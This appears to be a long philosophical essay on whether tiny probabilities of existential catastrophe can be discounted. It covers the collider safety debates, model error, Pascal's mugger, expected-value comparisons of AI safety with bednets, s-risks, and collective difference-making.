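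Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought they had failed to consider how many people would die. Six billion people were alive at the time, so a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allowed up to 120 expected deaths over the ten years. Kent thought RHIC would clearly never have received political approval if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. By his test, a risk to everyone on Earth is negligible only if it causes far less than one expected death, so its probability must be far below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

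The Brookhaven reviewers made a worse mistake in their first version, where they said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error", although it allowed 600,000 expected deaths. They withdrew the remark after Kent complained. Kent also misquoted one of their figures as twice its true value, and he did not correct the error until 2015.

The numbers in this dispute are upper limits. Kent says the true risk is zero if current theory is right, so 120 expected deaths is only the most that the bound allows. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. It would be absurd as a forecast of deaths, but Kent was asking whether the bound alone was reassuring, and the multiplication is fair for that purpose.

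Kent's test is much stricter than Buffon's threshold. With six billion people alive, Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would let someone ignore 600,000 expected deaths. The bound that the reviewers had to stop calling comfortable implied the same number. Some people involved in collider policy preferred an "asteroid test", which would accept a man-made risk of extinction if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which is roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everybody dies of something.

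### A flaw in the repair

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar, De Rújula and Heinz's argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being unsound. The second term of the formula would then exceed the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ if the chance of catastrophe, given an unsound argument, were more than about 1 in 150,000.

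Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) identified a gap in the safety case in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Survivorship bias weakens any argument from the Earth's own survival, because we would see a surviving Earth whether such disasters were rare or we had been extremely lucky. For most of the feared disasters, they argued, we can look at other planets and old stars instead. But this does not work for vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches, because nobody could see the bubble before it arrived.

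Tegmark and Bostrom tried to close the gap by using the date the Earth formed. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that natural disasters of this kind strike at most once in a billion years. The Brookhaven review had suggested that nature triggers them at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, so they put the annual risk from colliders below 10⁻¹².

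Kent objected to this too, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If a danger threatens a planet only after it has formed, a late planet is as likely as an early one to survive for a given time, so when it formed is no evidence about the danger. This objection is weaker against vacuum decay, which could destroy a region of space before any planet formed there. Tegmark and Bostrom's extended paper uses the Earth's late formation only for that case. Kent's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that on the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions, nature triggers the disasters only ten times as often as colliders would. That raises the bound from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Kent adds that nobody has given a good argument that those assumptions have a probability that is small compared with 10⁻¹².

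People feared that the next big machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at the European laboratory CERN, would make a black hole. Wilczek had earlier argued on theoretical grounds that the accelerators of the time could not do this, but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined his argument.

For the LHC, the physicists Giddings and Mangano therefore gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed:

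1. Several different theories imply that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth, which has survived.
3. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, it would either grow too slowly to matter or also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

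If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. They are not fully independent, since a deep mistake in physics could affect more than one, but together they still make a much better safety case than a single chain of 30 steps. CERN's own *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns".

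Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster if the case was unsound would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a further argument.

This seems to ask too much of the physicists, because an unsound argument often has a true conclusion. Critics found mistakes in several of these safety cases, yet both colliders have since run for years without harm. That record is only weak evidence, because a handful of harmless mistakes are too few to distinguish a 1 per cent chance of disaster from one in a million, and if a mistake had led to extinction, nobody would be left to record it.

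### What a figure of one in a trillion would take

To defend a probability of 10⁻¹², a sceptic has to keep both terms of the formula that low. If his argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the probability of catastrophe must be below one in a billion even when it is unsound. He therefore needs a second argument, almost as strong as the first, that catastrophe would still be that unlikely if the first is wrong.

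Some very small probabilities can be trusted. Lottery organisers rightly rely on chances far below one in a million, because a lottery is a simple machine that people have tested with millions of tickets. A near-zero estimate for human extinction lacks this support, because nobody has tested a model of extinction.

Existing models do badly even on dangers with a long record. Beard and colleagues describe a researcher who compared two estimates of how often extreme solar storms strike the Earth and could conclude only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Bayesian networks, which represent how the parts of a complicated system affect one another, were among the few methods they rated highly for handling uncertainty. When they wrote, nobody had yet used one to study existential risk directly.

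Grilo estimates the annual probability of extinction through nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², but even modest doubt about his method would raise that figure greatly. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the method is unsound, and the annual risk in that case is one in a million, the total is about 10⁻⁷ a year, or 17,000 times his estimate.

A near-zero estimate is harder to justify when it relies on a theory of consciousness that rules out digital suffering, because philosophers disagree about every such theory. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in the theory still accepts a 10 per cent chance that it is wrong. If the chance of an s-risk in that case were 1 per cent, the total would be 1 in 1,000.

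More work can strengthen a sceptic's case. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, estimating the same risk from separate theories, and having one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real. They also suggest checking whether a model correctly predicts smaller disasters, which are common enough to be counted.

### Whether the mugger benefits

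This reasoning may seem to prove too much. The argument that Pascal's mugger has no magic powers could, like any argument, be unsound, so the formula appears to raise the probability that he will keep his promise.

Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry, that nobody can strictly prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks balance. But when the stakes are vast enough, the balance would have to be almost perfect, as with the two grocery shops in Balfour's dialogue.

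A better answer is that any value for P(X | not A) also needs an argument, and that P(X | not A) can be extremely small. Suppose you hold one of ten million lottery tickets and have misunderstood how the organisers draw the winner. Your ticket still has about a one in ten million chance of winning, because your mistake gives you no reason to favour it over the others. The second term therefore stays tiny even if the chance of a mistake is quite high.

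The same applies to the mugger. If Pascal's argument against magic is unsound, it doesn't follow that this particular man has magic powers, or that he would use them to give Pascal exactly 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, and that the promise then has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The second term is 10⁻²⁴, so the promise has an expected value of a millionth of a day. The mugger can still offer 10³⁰ days instead. Allowing for model error doesn't protect Pascal from that, but it doesn't help the mugger either, since he could already raise his offer to anyone whose credence was above zero.

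Strangelets differ from the mugger's promise because physicists had described a way for them to form and spread before anyone asked whether RHIC was safe. If the reassuring theory was wrong in certain respects, disaster was much more likely. Likewise, if a sceptic is wrong to think that no engineered pathogen could reach isolated communities, one of the main obstacles to extinction disappears.

### Whether there is a floor

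The formula sets a lower limit, since P(X) cannot be less than P(X | not A) × P(not A), but that limit is only as reliable as our estimates of the two factors. Error rates in science and medicine can help us estimate P(not A), but we can't use them to estimate how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails. The formula therefore doesn't give a general minimum probability for every imagined catastrophe. It does show that we shouldn't take 10⁻¹² from a calculation and treat it as the probability of the event.

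How much this matters to a sceptic depends on how low a probability he needs to establish. For each level, the table shows how improbable the catastrophe must be, given that his argument is unsound, for the second term to stay below that level.

| Level to stay below | Argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound | Argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Any probability below 1 |
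| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | About 1 in 1,400 | About 1 in 14 |
| Kent, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 62.5 million | 1 in 625,000 |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 1 in 20 trillion | 1 in 200 billion |

Nobody is likely to defend the figures in the last row for a danger that people barely understand, so a sceptic who accepts Monton's threshold can't use a model to show that the probability is below it. Buffon's threshold is far easier to meet, requiring an argument that is 99 per cent likely to be sound and some reason to think that disaster would still be improbable if the argument failed. The sceptic has both for asteroids. For AI and engineered pathogens, he would first have to find an argument that strong for a low figure.

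## How the verdict changes the expected-value case

Whether preventing a catastrophe is worth the money depends on how probable it is, what prevention costs and how much would be lost, so a lower probability alone does not show that prevention would be a waste. The argument for reducing these risks does not always depend on future generations, so it helps to leave them out at first.

### Counting only people alive today

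In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk from AI by at least 1 per cent in relative terms, for example from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. With eight billion people alive, saving one expected life then costs $12.50 divided by the risk.

| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
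|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8 million | $125 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon's threshold) | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 80 | $12.5 million |
| Zero | None | No benefit at any price |

Bednets against malaria are the usual comparison. Using figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, Kosonen puts the cost of saving a life with them at a little over $4,000, while Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, puts it at $5,000. At $5,000, AI safety saves lives more cheaply than bednets only if the risk is above 1 in 400. The superforecasters of 2022 gave extinction from AI a 0.38 per cent chance by 2100, which implies a cost of about $3,300 a life. The sceptics of 2023 gave an existential catastrophe from AI a 0.12 per cent chance. If all of that were extinction, saving a life would cost about $10,400, roughly twice as much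 as with bednets.

Governments pay far more than charities to save a life. According to Thorstad, many value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. At $50,000 a year, saving someone with 40 years left is worth $2 million, and the $1 billion is well spent if the risk is above 1 in 160,000. A government that followed Buffon and ignored every risk below 1 in 10,000 would therefore turn down some programmes that are worth their cost by its own valuation.

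These prices assume that $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 per cent. If it cut the risk by only a hundredth of that, every price in the table would be a hundred times higher. Other dangers cost more to reduce. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that a 1 per cent cut in the risk of an extinction-level pandemic would take $250 billion. If that risk is 1 in 22,000 per century, each life saved would cost about $69 million. Finding the remaining large asteroids would cost about $45 billion per life saved. The table also counts a death in 2090 as a whole life lost, though most people alive now would have died by then anyway.

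### Shivani's $10,000

The lives of future people could make up for these prices. Kosonen adapts an example from Greaves and MacAskill in which a donor called Shivani has $10,000 to give away, which would save 2.5 lives if spent on bednets. Kosonen treats longtermism as true for Shivani if giving the money to reduce an existential risk would add more than 2.5 lives in the far future, meaning 100 years from now onward.

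For AI she assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe over the next century, which she considers very conservative. Shivani's gift is one 100,000th of $1 billion, so it buys one 100,000th of the 1 per cent cut:

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 10⁻¹⁰

For this reduction to add 2.5 lives, the future it protects must contain 25 billion people (2.5 ÷ 10⁻¹⁰). Similar calculations for the other two dangers give much larger numbers. The last column assumes a steady population of 11 billion people who each live for 80 years.

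| Danger | Cut in probability from $10,000 | Future people needed | Expected survival needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemics | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroids | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

As the estimated risk from AI falls, the number of future people needed before Shivani should prefer AI safety to bednets rises in proportion. If the risk is zero, no number is enough. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1 million instead of 1 in 1,000 needs 25 trillion future people, or about 180,000 years' worth at the same population.

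### The Small Future Argument

A critic can accept these sums but deny that the future is big enough for a tiny cut in risk to matter. Most of the very large estimates of future population rely on space settlement or digital minds. If those prospects are so unlikely that we should ignore them, the critic says, the population that remains is too small. Kosonen calls this the Small Future Argument. It fits well with Tail Discounting, which removes the best possible outcomes along with the worst.

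Her answer is that people could simply go on living on Earth.

| Humanity's expected survival | Future people | Gifts that beat bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 87,000 years, from the limit on natural risks | 12 trillion | AI |
| 1 million years, typical of hominins | 140 trillion | AI, pandemics |
| 1 billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable | 140,000 trillion | All three |

The gift to AI safety needs much less than any of these. It needs an expected survival of 265 years, which humanity has if the chance of extinction is at most 0.38 per cent a year. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century is about half that rate. Discounting small probabilities barely shortens the 265 years, because the next 2,000 years contribute 264 of them. Even at 0.38 per cent a year, humanity has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of surviving for 2,000 years, which is above Buffon's threshold. Kosonen adds that it would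 be overconfident to be nearly certain that people will neither settle space nor create digital minds.

This answer is good for AI but weaker for pandemics and asteroids, because the first two survival times come from species and periods without nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. If the total risk stayed at 1 in 6 every century, humanity could expect only about 460 years beyond the first hundred, or roughly 64 billion people. That is more than AI safety requires, but about a two-thousandth of what pandemic prevention requires.

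The steady population of 11 billion is doubtful too. Thorstad cites work by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who assume that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. On that assumption, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills humanity off. This is close to the 25 billion that Shivani needs for AI. Kosonen's test also excludes the first century, when many of these births would occur. But nobody can be sure that fertility will stay low for thousands of years. A 1 per cent chance that Earth's population stays at 11 billion for 87,000 years adds 120 billion people in expectation, and 1 per cent is far above every threshold in the dispute.

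### Why a high risk shrinks the future

Pessimists usually take a high risk of extinction as a reason to spend more on preventing it. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that a high risk can instead make prevention less valuable. It begins with a model that Ord devised. Each century of human life is worth v, and each has the same chance r of bringing extinction. A century counts only if humanity gets through it, so the first adds v(1 − r) to the expected value of the future, the second adds v(1 − r)², and so on:

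v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The whole future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone.

1. Humanity's chance of getting through this century rises by fr.
2. If it does get through, it has this century, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r) ÷ r. Together they are worth v ÷ r.
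3. The programme is therefore worth fr × v ÷ r, which is fv.

The risk cancels out because a higher risk gives the programme more danger to remove but also makes the people it saves more likely to die out soon afterwards. Halving a risk of 20 per cent is therefore worth as much as halving a risk of 2 per cent. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only v, the value of one extra century of human life.

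With Kosonen's population figure, a century contains about 14 billion lives, so she calculates that Shivani should choose a longtermist cause if she can cut the total risk by a five-billionth of its current level. But a donor who can cut it by only a trillionth adds about a hundredth of a life in expectation.

We often know how much a programme lowers the risk in absolute terms, but not as a fraction of the total risk. A fixed cut of size a is worth a × v ÷ r, so a higher estimate of the total risk makes the cut less valuable. The next table applies this formula to Shivani's three gifts.

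| Total risk per century | Lives added through AI safety | Through pandemic prevention | Through asteroid detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| 1% | 140 | 0.03 | 0.00004 |
| 0.1% | 1,400 | 0.3 | 0.0004 |

In every row, AI safety saves more lives in expectation than the 2.5 from bednets, but less than three times as many when the total risk is 20 per cent. The other two gifts save fewer than bednets in every row. Thorstad found a similar change when he reworked one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates for pandemics. The original estimate was $18 to $50 per year of life, but the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the total risk is 20 per cent per century and the programme affects only this century.

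A pessimist might object that future centuries will be worth more than this one. *High risk, low reward* tests several ways the value of each century could grow, using a programme that cuts this century's risk by a relative 10%.

| How value grows | Worth at 20% risk per century | Worth at 0.2% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 50 |
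| With the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 75 million |

Growth strengthens the expected-value case for everyone, but far more for optimists about extinction than for pessimists. A programme that lowers the risk in all future centuries also adds little to the pessimist's case. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth only five ninths of a century.

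### The time of perils

The pessimist's best way out is the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk is high now but will soon fall for good, anyone who helps humanity through the dangerous period also secures the long safe one that follows. Suppose the period lasts N centuries, including this one, and the safe future after it is worth S. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction f is then worth

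fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first part is never more than fv. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of safety, and it can be enormous if S is large. But it shrinks quickly as N grows, because each extra dangerous century is another chance to fail. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent.

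| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period therefore has to be short and the later risk very low. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need a risk of no more than about two in a million per century.

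*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser. The paper objects that neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. For example, a wiser humanity might be more united, and so protect everyone rather than leave each country to protect its own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so unity could make safety at most about twenty times as important to such a country.

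The second reason comes from a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, this spending can eventually drive the risk towards zero. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology, which people also need for safety. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, but each country would like the others to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

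The third reason is settling other planets. This would protect against asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth would probably not be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

These are good objections to being confident that safety is near, but they are much weaker against giving it a modest chance. *High risk, low reward* also sets aside one of the most discussed possibilities, that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage the risks.

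### How much credence in safety the argument needs

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, begins by distinguishing dangers that recur from dangers that humanity faces once. Nuclear war remains possible every year for as long as the weapons exist. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it arrives, but if humanity survives its arrival, much of the danger may be over. Such an AI might also prove impossible to build. Assuming a constant yearly risk means counting the danger of AI's arrival again every year, even though it would arrive only once.

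The reply also relies on uncertainty about the size of the risk. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this annual figure is at least ten times too high. At 0.01 per cent a year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is 37 per cent. Someone who finds the two annual figures equally credible should put the chance of lasting that long at about 18 per cent, thousands of times higher than Stern's figure implies. Nearly all of that 18 per cent comes from the lower risk estimate.

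*Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. A reader asked why the estimate wasn't 0.5 or 50 per cent, and the author replied that it was a subjective judgement. But even 0.5 per cent would be well above Buffon's threshold, so this version of the argument doesn't rely on tiny probabilities at that step.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes a similar point with smaller numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that near-perfect safety is possible and, if it is, a 10 per cent chance that nothing else kills humanity first. Preventing a catastrophe now is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were certain to follow. If the safe future would contain 10⁴⁸ people, a hundredth of that is still 10⁴⁶ people.

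Bentham's Bulldog is right that Thorstad would have to show that the time of perils hypothesis is almost certainly false, not just make a good case against it. But the reply changes what longtermists are claiming. As a commenter pointed out, their argument used to require only dangerous technology and a large future, but now it also requires technology that can reduce every other risk to almost nothing. Funders who doubt that such technology is possible may find the argument much less attractive.

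Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to a small chance of infinitely many happy minds, which makes the argument fanatical and gives up the advantage of the 10 per cent figures. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* examined 20 combinations of risk and growth and found that the value of reducing risk was finite in all of them. It infers that a scenario given minuscule credence would not overshadow the rest. When every value is finite, a small enough credence does make a scenario's contribution negligible, but a credence of 1 per cent may not be small enough. If value grows as the square of time and the risk is 0.02 per cent per century, the one-tenth cut in risk is worth 5 million centuries, so a 1 per cent credence in that scenario contributes 50,000 centuries.

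Rethink Priorities also generalises the time of perils to a series of "great filters", periods of unusually high risk with calmer periods between them. Someone who expects several such periods should expect less value from surviving the first than someone who expects only one.

### How long a good effect lasts

The benefit of a successful effort to save humanity may not last. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calls an event that cancels this benefit an "exogenous nullifying event". For example, a later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the effort saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place, so saving humanity would have made no lasting difference.

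He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme that gives people a total of 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is reducing existential risk, where he deliberately assumes a small effect. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of surviving the millennium by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

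Tarsney assumes that if people stay on Earth, they produce six billion years of healthy life annually. Multiplying this by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives 0.00012 healthy years for each year the benefit lasts, so the benefit would have to last about 83 million years to match the health programme. The yearly chance of a nullifying event must therefore be below about 1 in 83 million, which he considers extremely demanding. The chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth alone could exceed this.

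If people settle the stars, the benefit grows instead. In Tarsney's other model, settlement starts in the year 3022 and spreads in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, so the settled volume grows with the cube of time. The yearly chance of a nullifying event then only has to be below 1 in 7,400. Thorstad thinks settlers would spend about a thousand years filling each new planet before moving on. This would slow the expansion twentyfold and lower the limit to about 1 in 69,000.

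Nobody knows the rate of nullifying events, and Tarsney argues that we shouldn't settle on a single best guess. In the star-settling model, a rate of 1 in 100 million a year makes reducing existential risk 4.4 trillion times as valuable as the health programme. Giving that scenario a one-in-a-trillion probability is enough to make reducing existential risk the better choice. He concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities.

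The effort can also be worth more than the health programme under less extreme assumptions. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, it is about 33,000 times as valuable in the star-settling model. Someone who gives this case a 1 per cent chance should still value the effort more than 300 times as highly as the health programme. She isn't being fanatical about the future of civilisation, but she is still relying on a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance that the money makes the difference.

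### When survival might be bad

All these sums depend on the assumption that survival is good. If the average century contained more bad than good, v would be negative and so would fv, and a programme that prevented extinction would do harm. A small chance of a terrible future can also make the expected value of survival negative if that future is bad enough.

An s-risk doesn't automatically make survival bad. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, where the happy outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one, a person would prefer extinction only if they thought one unhappy life outweighs ten billion happy ones. It is harder to tell whether survival has positive expected value if the unhappy might outnumber the happy, or if preventing severe suffering matters much more than creating happiness.

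Suppose extinction has a 10 per cent chance and a value of zero. If humanity survives, there is a 99 per cent chance of a good future worth 100 units and a 1 per cent chance of an s-risk worth −20,000. The expected value of survival is then 99 − 200, or −101 units.

| Risks a person counts | Value of cutting extinction risk by one percentage point | Value of cutting the chance of the s-risk by a tenth |
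|---|---|---|
| Both | −1 | 18 |
| Extinction only | 1 | 0 |
| The s-risk only | 0 | 20 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Someone who sets only the probability of the s-risk to zero concludes that preventing extinction is good when it is bad. If they instead set only the probability of extinction to zero, their mistake about the s-risk is smaller. They slightly overrate it because they ignore the chance that humanity goes extinct first. But they also conclude that preventing extinction has no effect, so they miss the harm that preventing it does.

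The numbers are invented, and milder ones change the result. If the s-risk is worth −1,000 units, the expected value of survival is 89 units, and leaving out the s-risk makes survival look only about an eighth better than it is. The expected value of survival becomes negative only if the s-risk is worth less than −9,900 units.

Probability discounting can easily produce this bias. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of the s-risk is 1 in 100,000, a person who applies Buffon's threshold to each separately will count extinction but ignore the s-risk, however bad it is. Tail Discounting cuts both ends equally, but it can still remove far more expected suffering than expected happiness, or the reverse.

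Thorstad's argument about background risk applies to s-risks too. Astronomical suffering that depends on settling other stars can happen only if humanity survives long enough to settle them. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, humanity has an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. Someone who thinks extinction is likely should therefore discount both distant s-risks and the prospect of a long and happy future.

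## Whether one actor's chance of making a difference is too small to count

A donor can accept that extinction is a serious risk and still doubt that her own money will change anything. Shivani's $10,000 lowered the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 1 in 10 billion. Buffon and Condorcet would take the 1 in 1,000 risk itself seriously but ignore a chance as small as Shivani's. Under what Kosonen calls the No Difference Argument, a person should ignore her chance of affecting whether an existential catastrophe occurs because that chance is so small.

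### Ignoring the states in which a choice matters

Naive and Tail Discounting ignore some outcomes, but they would not obviously ignore a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The No Difference Argument therefore needs a different rule, which Kosonen calls State Discounting. A state is a way the world might be that, together with a person's choice, determines what happens. Under State Discounting, a person ignores every state with a negligible probability and compares her options in the remaining states.

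| State | Probability | Shivani gives to AI safety | Shivani does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe whatever she does | About 1 in 1,000 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Her gift decides the matter | 1 in 10 billion | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| AI causes no catastrophe whatever she does | About 999 in 1,000 | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

If Shivani ignores the middle row, her gift to AI safety achieves nothing. Bednets save lives in every state, so she buys bednets.

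Shivani also loses most of her basis for choosing between good and bad AI charities. Barrington points out that people who exclude a state become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Kosonen's version of the rule breaks ties by ordinary expected utility, so she would still pick the better of two AI charities if they were otherwise equal. But she would pick the worse one if it sent its donors a free mug.

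### How to divide up the states

The table's three rows are only one way to divide the possibilities, and finer divisions cause the same problem here that dividing a century into hours causes for Naive Discounting. If a government's 1 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe is spread evenly over 1,000 months, and each month counts as a separate state, then each month's share falls below Buffon's threshold and the whole 1 per cent is ignored. Kosonen calls this the State Individuation Problem.

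A discounter could insist on using the three rows, since they at least match his question. Kosonen replies that this choice seems arbitrary and shows that it can lead to circular preferences. Suppose Shivani ignores any state with a probability below 2 per cent (an unrealistically high threshold, but easy to follow) and has three options.

| Option | Chance of an AI catastrophe | Lives saved now |
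|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 5% | 2 |
| Mixed programme | 4% | 1 |
| Pure AI safety | 3% | 0 |

She prefers pure AI safety to bednets, because a difference of two percentage points counts. She prefers bednets to the mixed programme, because a difference of one point doesn't count and bednets save more people now. She prefers the mixed programme to pure AI safety for the same reason. Her preferences form a cycle, which exposes her to a money pump.

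She could avoid the circle by dividing up the states with all three options in view. The two points that separate bednets from pure AI safety then become two states of one point each, so she ignores both and buys bednets. But without the mixed programme she would have chosen pure AI safety, so adding an option she does not choose has changed her decision.

Comparing each option only with doing nothing also removes this circle. But if she then sorts the states by the value of their outcomes, she can end up choosing an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Naive Discounting has the same fault.

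### The asteroid

Kosonen's more general objection doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the states. It concerns an asteroid that many people could try to stop. The following numbers are invented.

An asteroid that will kill all eight billion people is certain to hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Five million households each own a small rocket. A launch costs $100 and has an independent one-in-a-million chance of deflecting the asteroid. If every household launches, the chance that at least one rocket succeeds is

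1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^5,000,000 ≈ 99.3%

Spending $500 million would almost certainly save humanity. But each household's chance of making the difference is at most one in a million, which is below both of the old thresholds. A household that ignores chances this small will therefore keep its $100. If every household does the same, there will be no launch and everyone will die.

Someone who maximises expected value would launch her rocket no matter what she expected the others to do. If nobody else launches, her rocket saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If everybody else does, her rocket matters only if all the others miss, so its chance of making the difference falls to about 1 in 150 million. Launching it still saves about 54 lives in expectation for $100.

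Parfit called a case like this an Each-We Dilemma, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but together they do worse by the same standards. These households may all be perfectly altruistic, although selfishness often produces such results.

### Judging the group's chance

Kosonen thinks a discounter can avoid the dilemma only by accepting what she calls Collective Difference-Making. On this view, people should consider whether they and others together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. The discounter might choose a threshold low enough to prevent such dilemmas, or add up everyone's chances before applying the threshold. The households together have a 99.3 per cent chance of making a difference, so each should launch.

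Collective Difference-Making doesn't require anyone to pay Pascal's mugger. If a billion people pay him, the chance that any of them gets the promised happy days is hardly higher than if one person pays, because every payment depends on whether he has magic powers. The rockets are different because each can succeed when the others fail.

Kosonen considers several grounds for the view. One is that groups, like individuals, have reasons to act, and that their members have a reason to play their part even if they have never met. Another comes from the philosopher Julia Nefsky, who argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. The act can do this as long as it is still open whether the outcome will happen and whether enough people will act to bring it about. Kosonen is unsure that Nefsky would apply this to the asteroid case, where each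 rocket might succeed alone.

A third ground is rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. By that standard, "launch your rocket" is a better rule than "keep your $100".

The fourth is evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how well one can expect things to go given that one performs them, whether or not the acts cause the results. If a household's decision to launch is good evidence that similar households will launch too, it should count their chances along with its own. Whether the combined chance is large enough depends on how strong the evidence is. A hundred launches would reach Buffon's threshold, so the household needs only a weak connection with the other five million households. Shivani would need her gift to be evidence of about a million gifts of the same size.

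### Why count choices that others control?

A reader of *Summary*, an outline of Kosonen's argument, objects that a consequentialist has no reason to care about the group's chance. A utilitarian compares the expected results of her own options. Those options don't include what five million households could do together, and she can't work that out from the options she has. The reader is not persuaded by rule consequentialism, since nobody gets to choose the rules that everyone else follows. They find evidential decision theory plausible, but doubt that it makes enough difference unless we count people like us across a vast multiverse.

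This is a good objection to Collective Difference-Making, but it does little to defend discounting. The utilitarian who maximises expected value launched her rocket because 54 lives are worth more than $100, so she never needed to appeal to the group's chance of making a difference.

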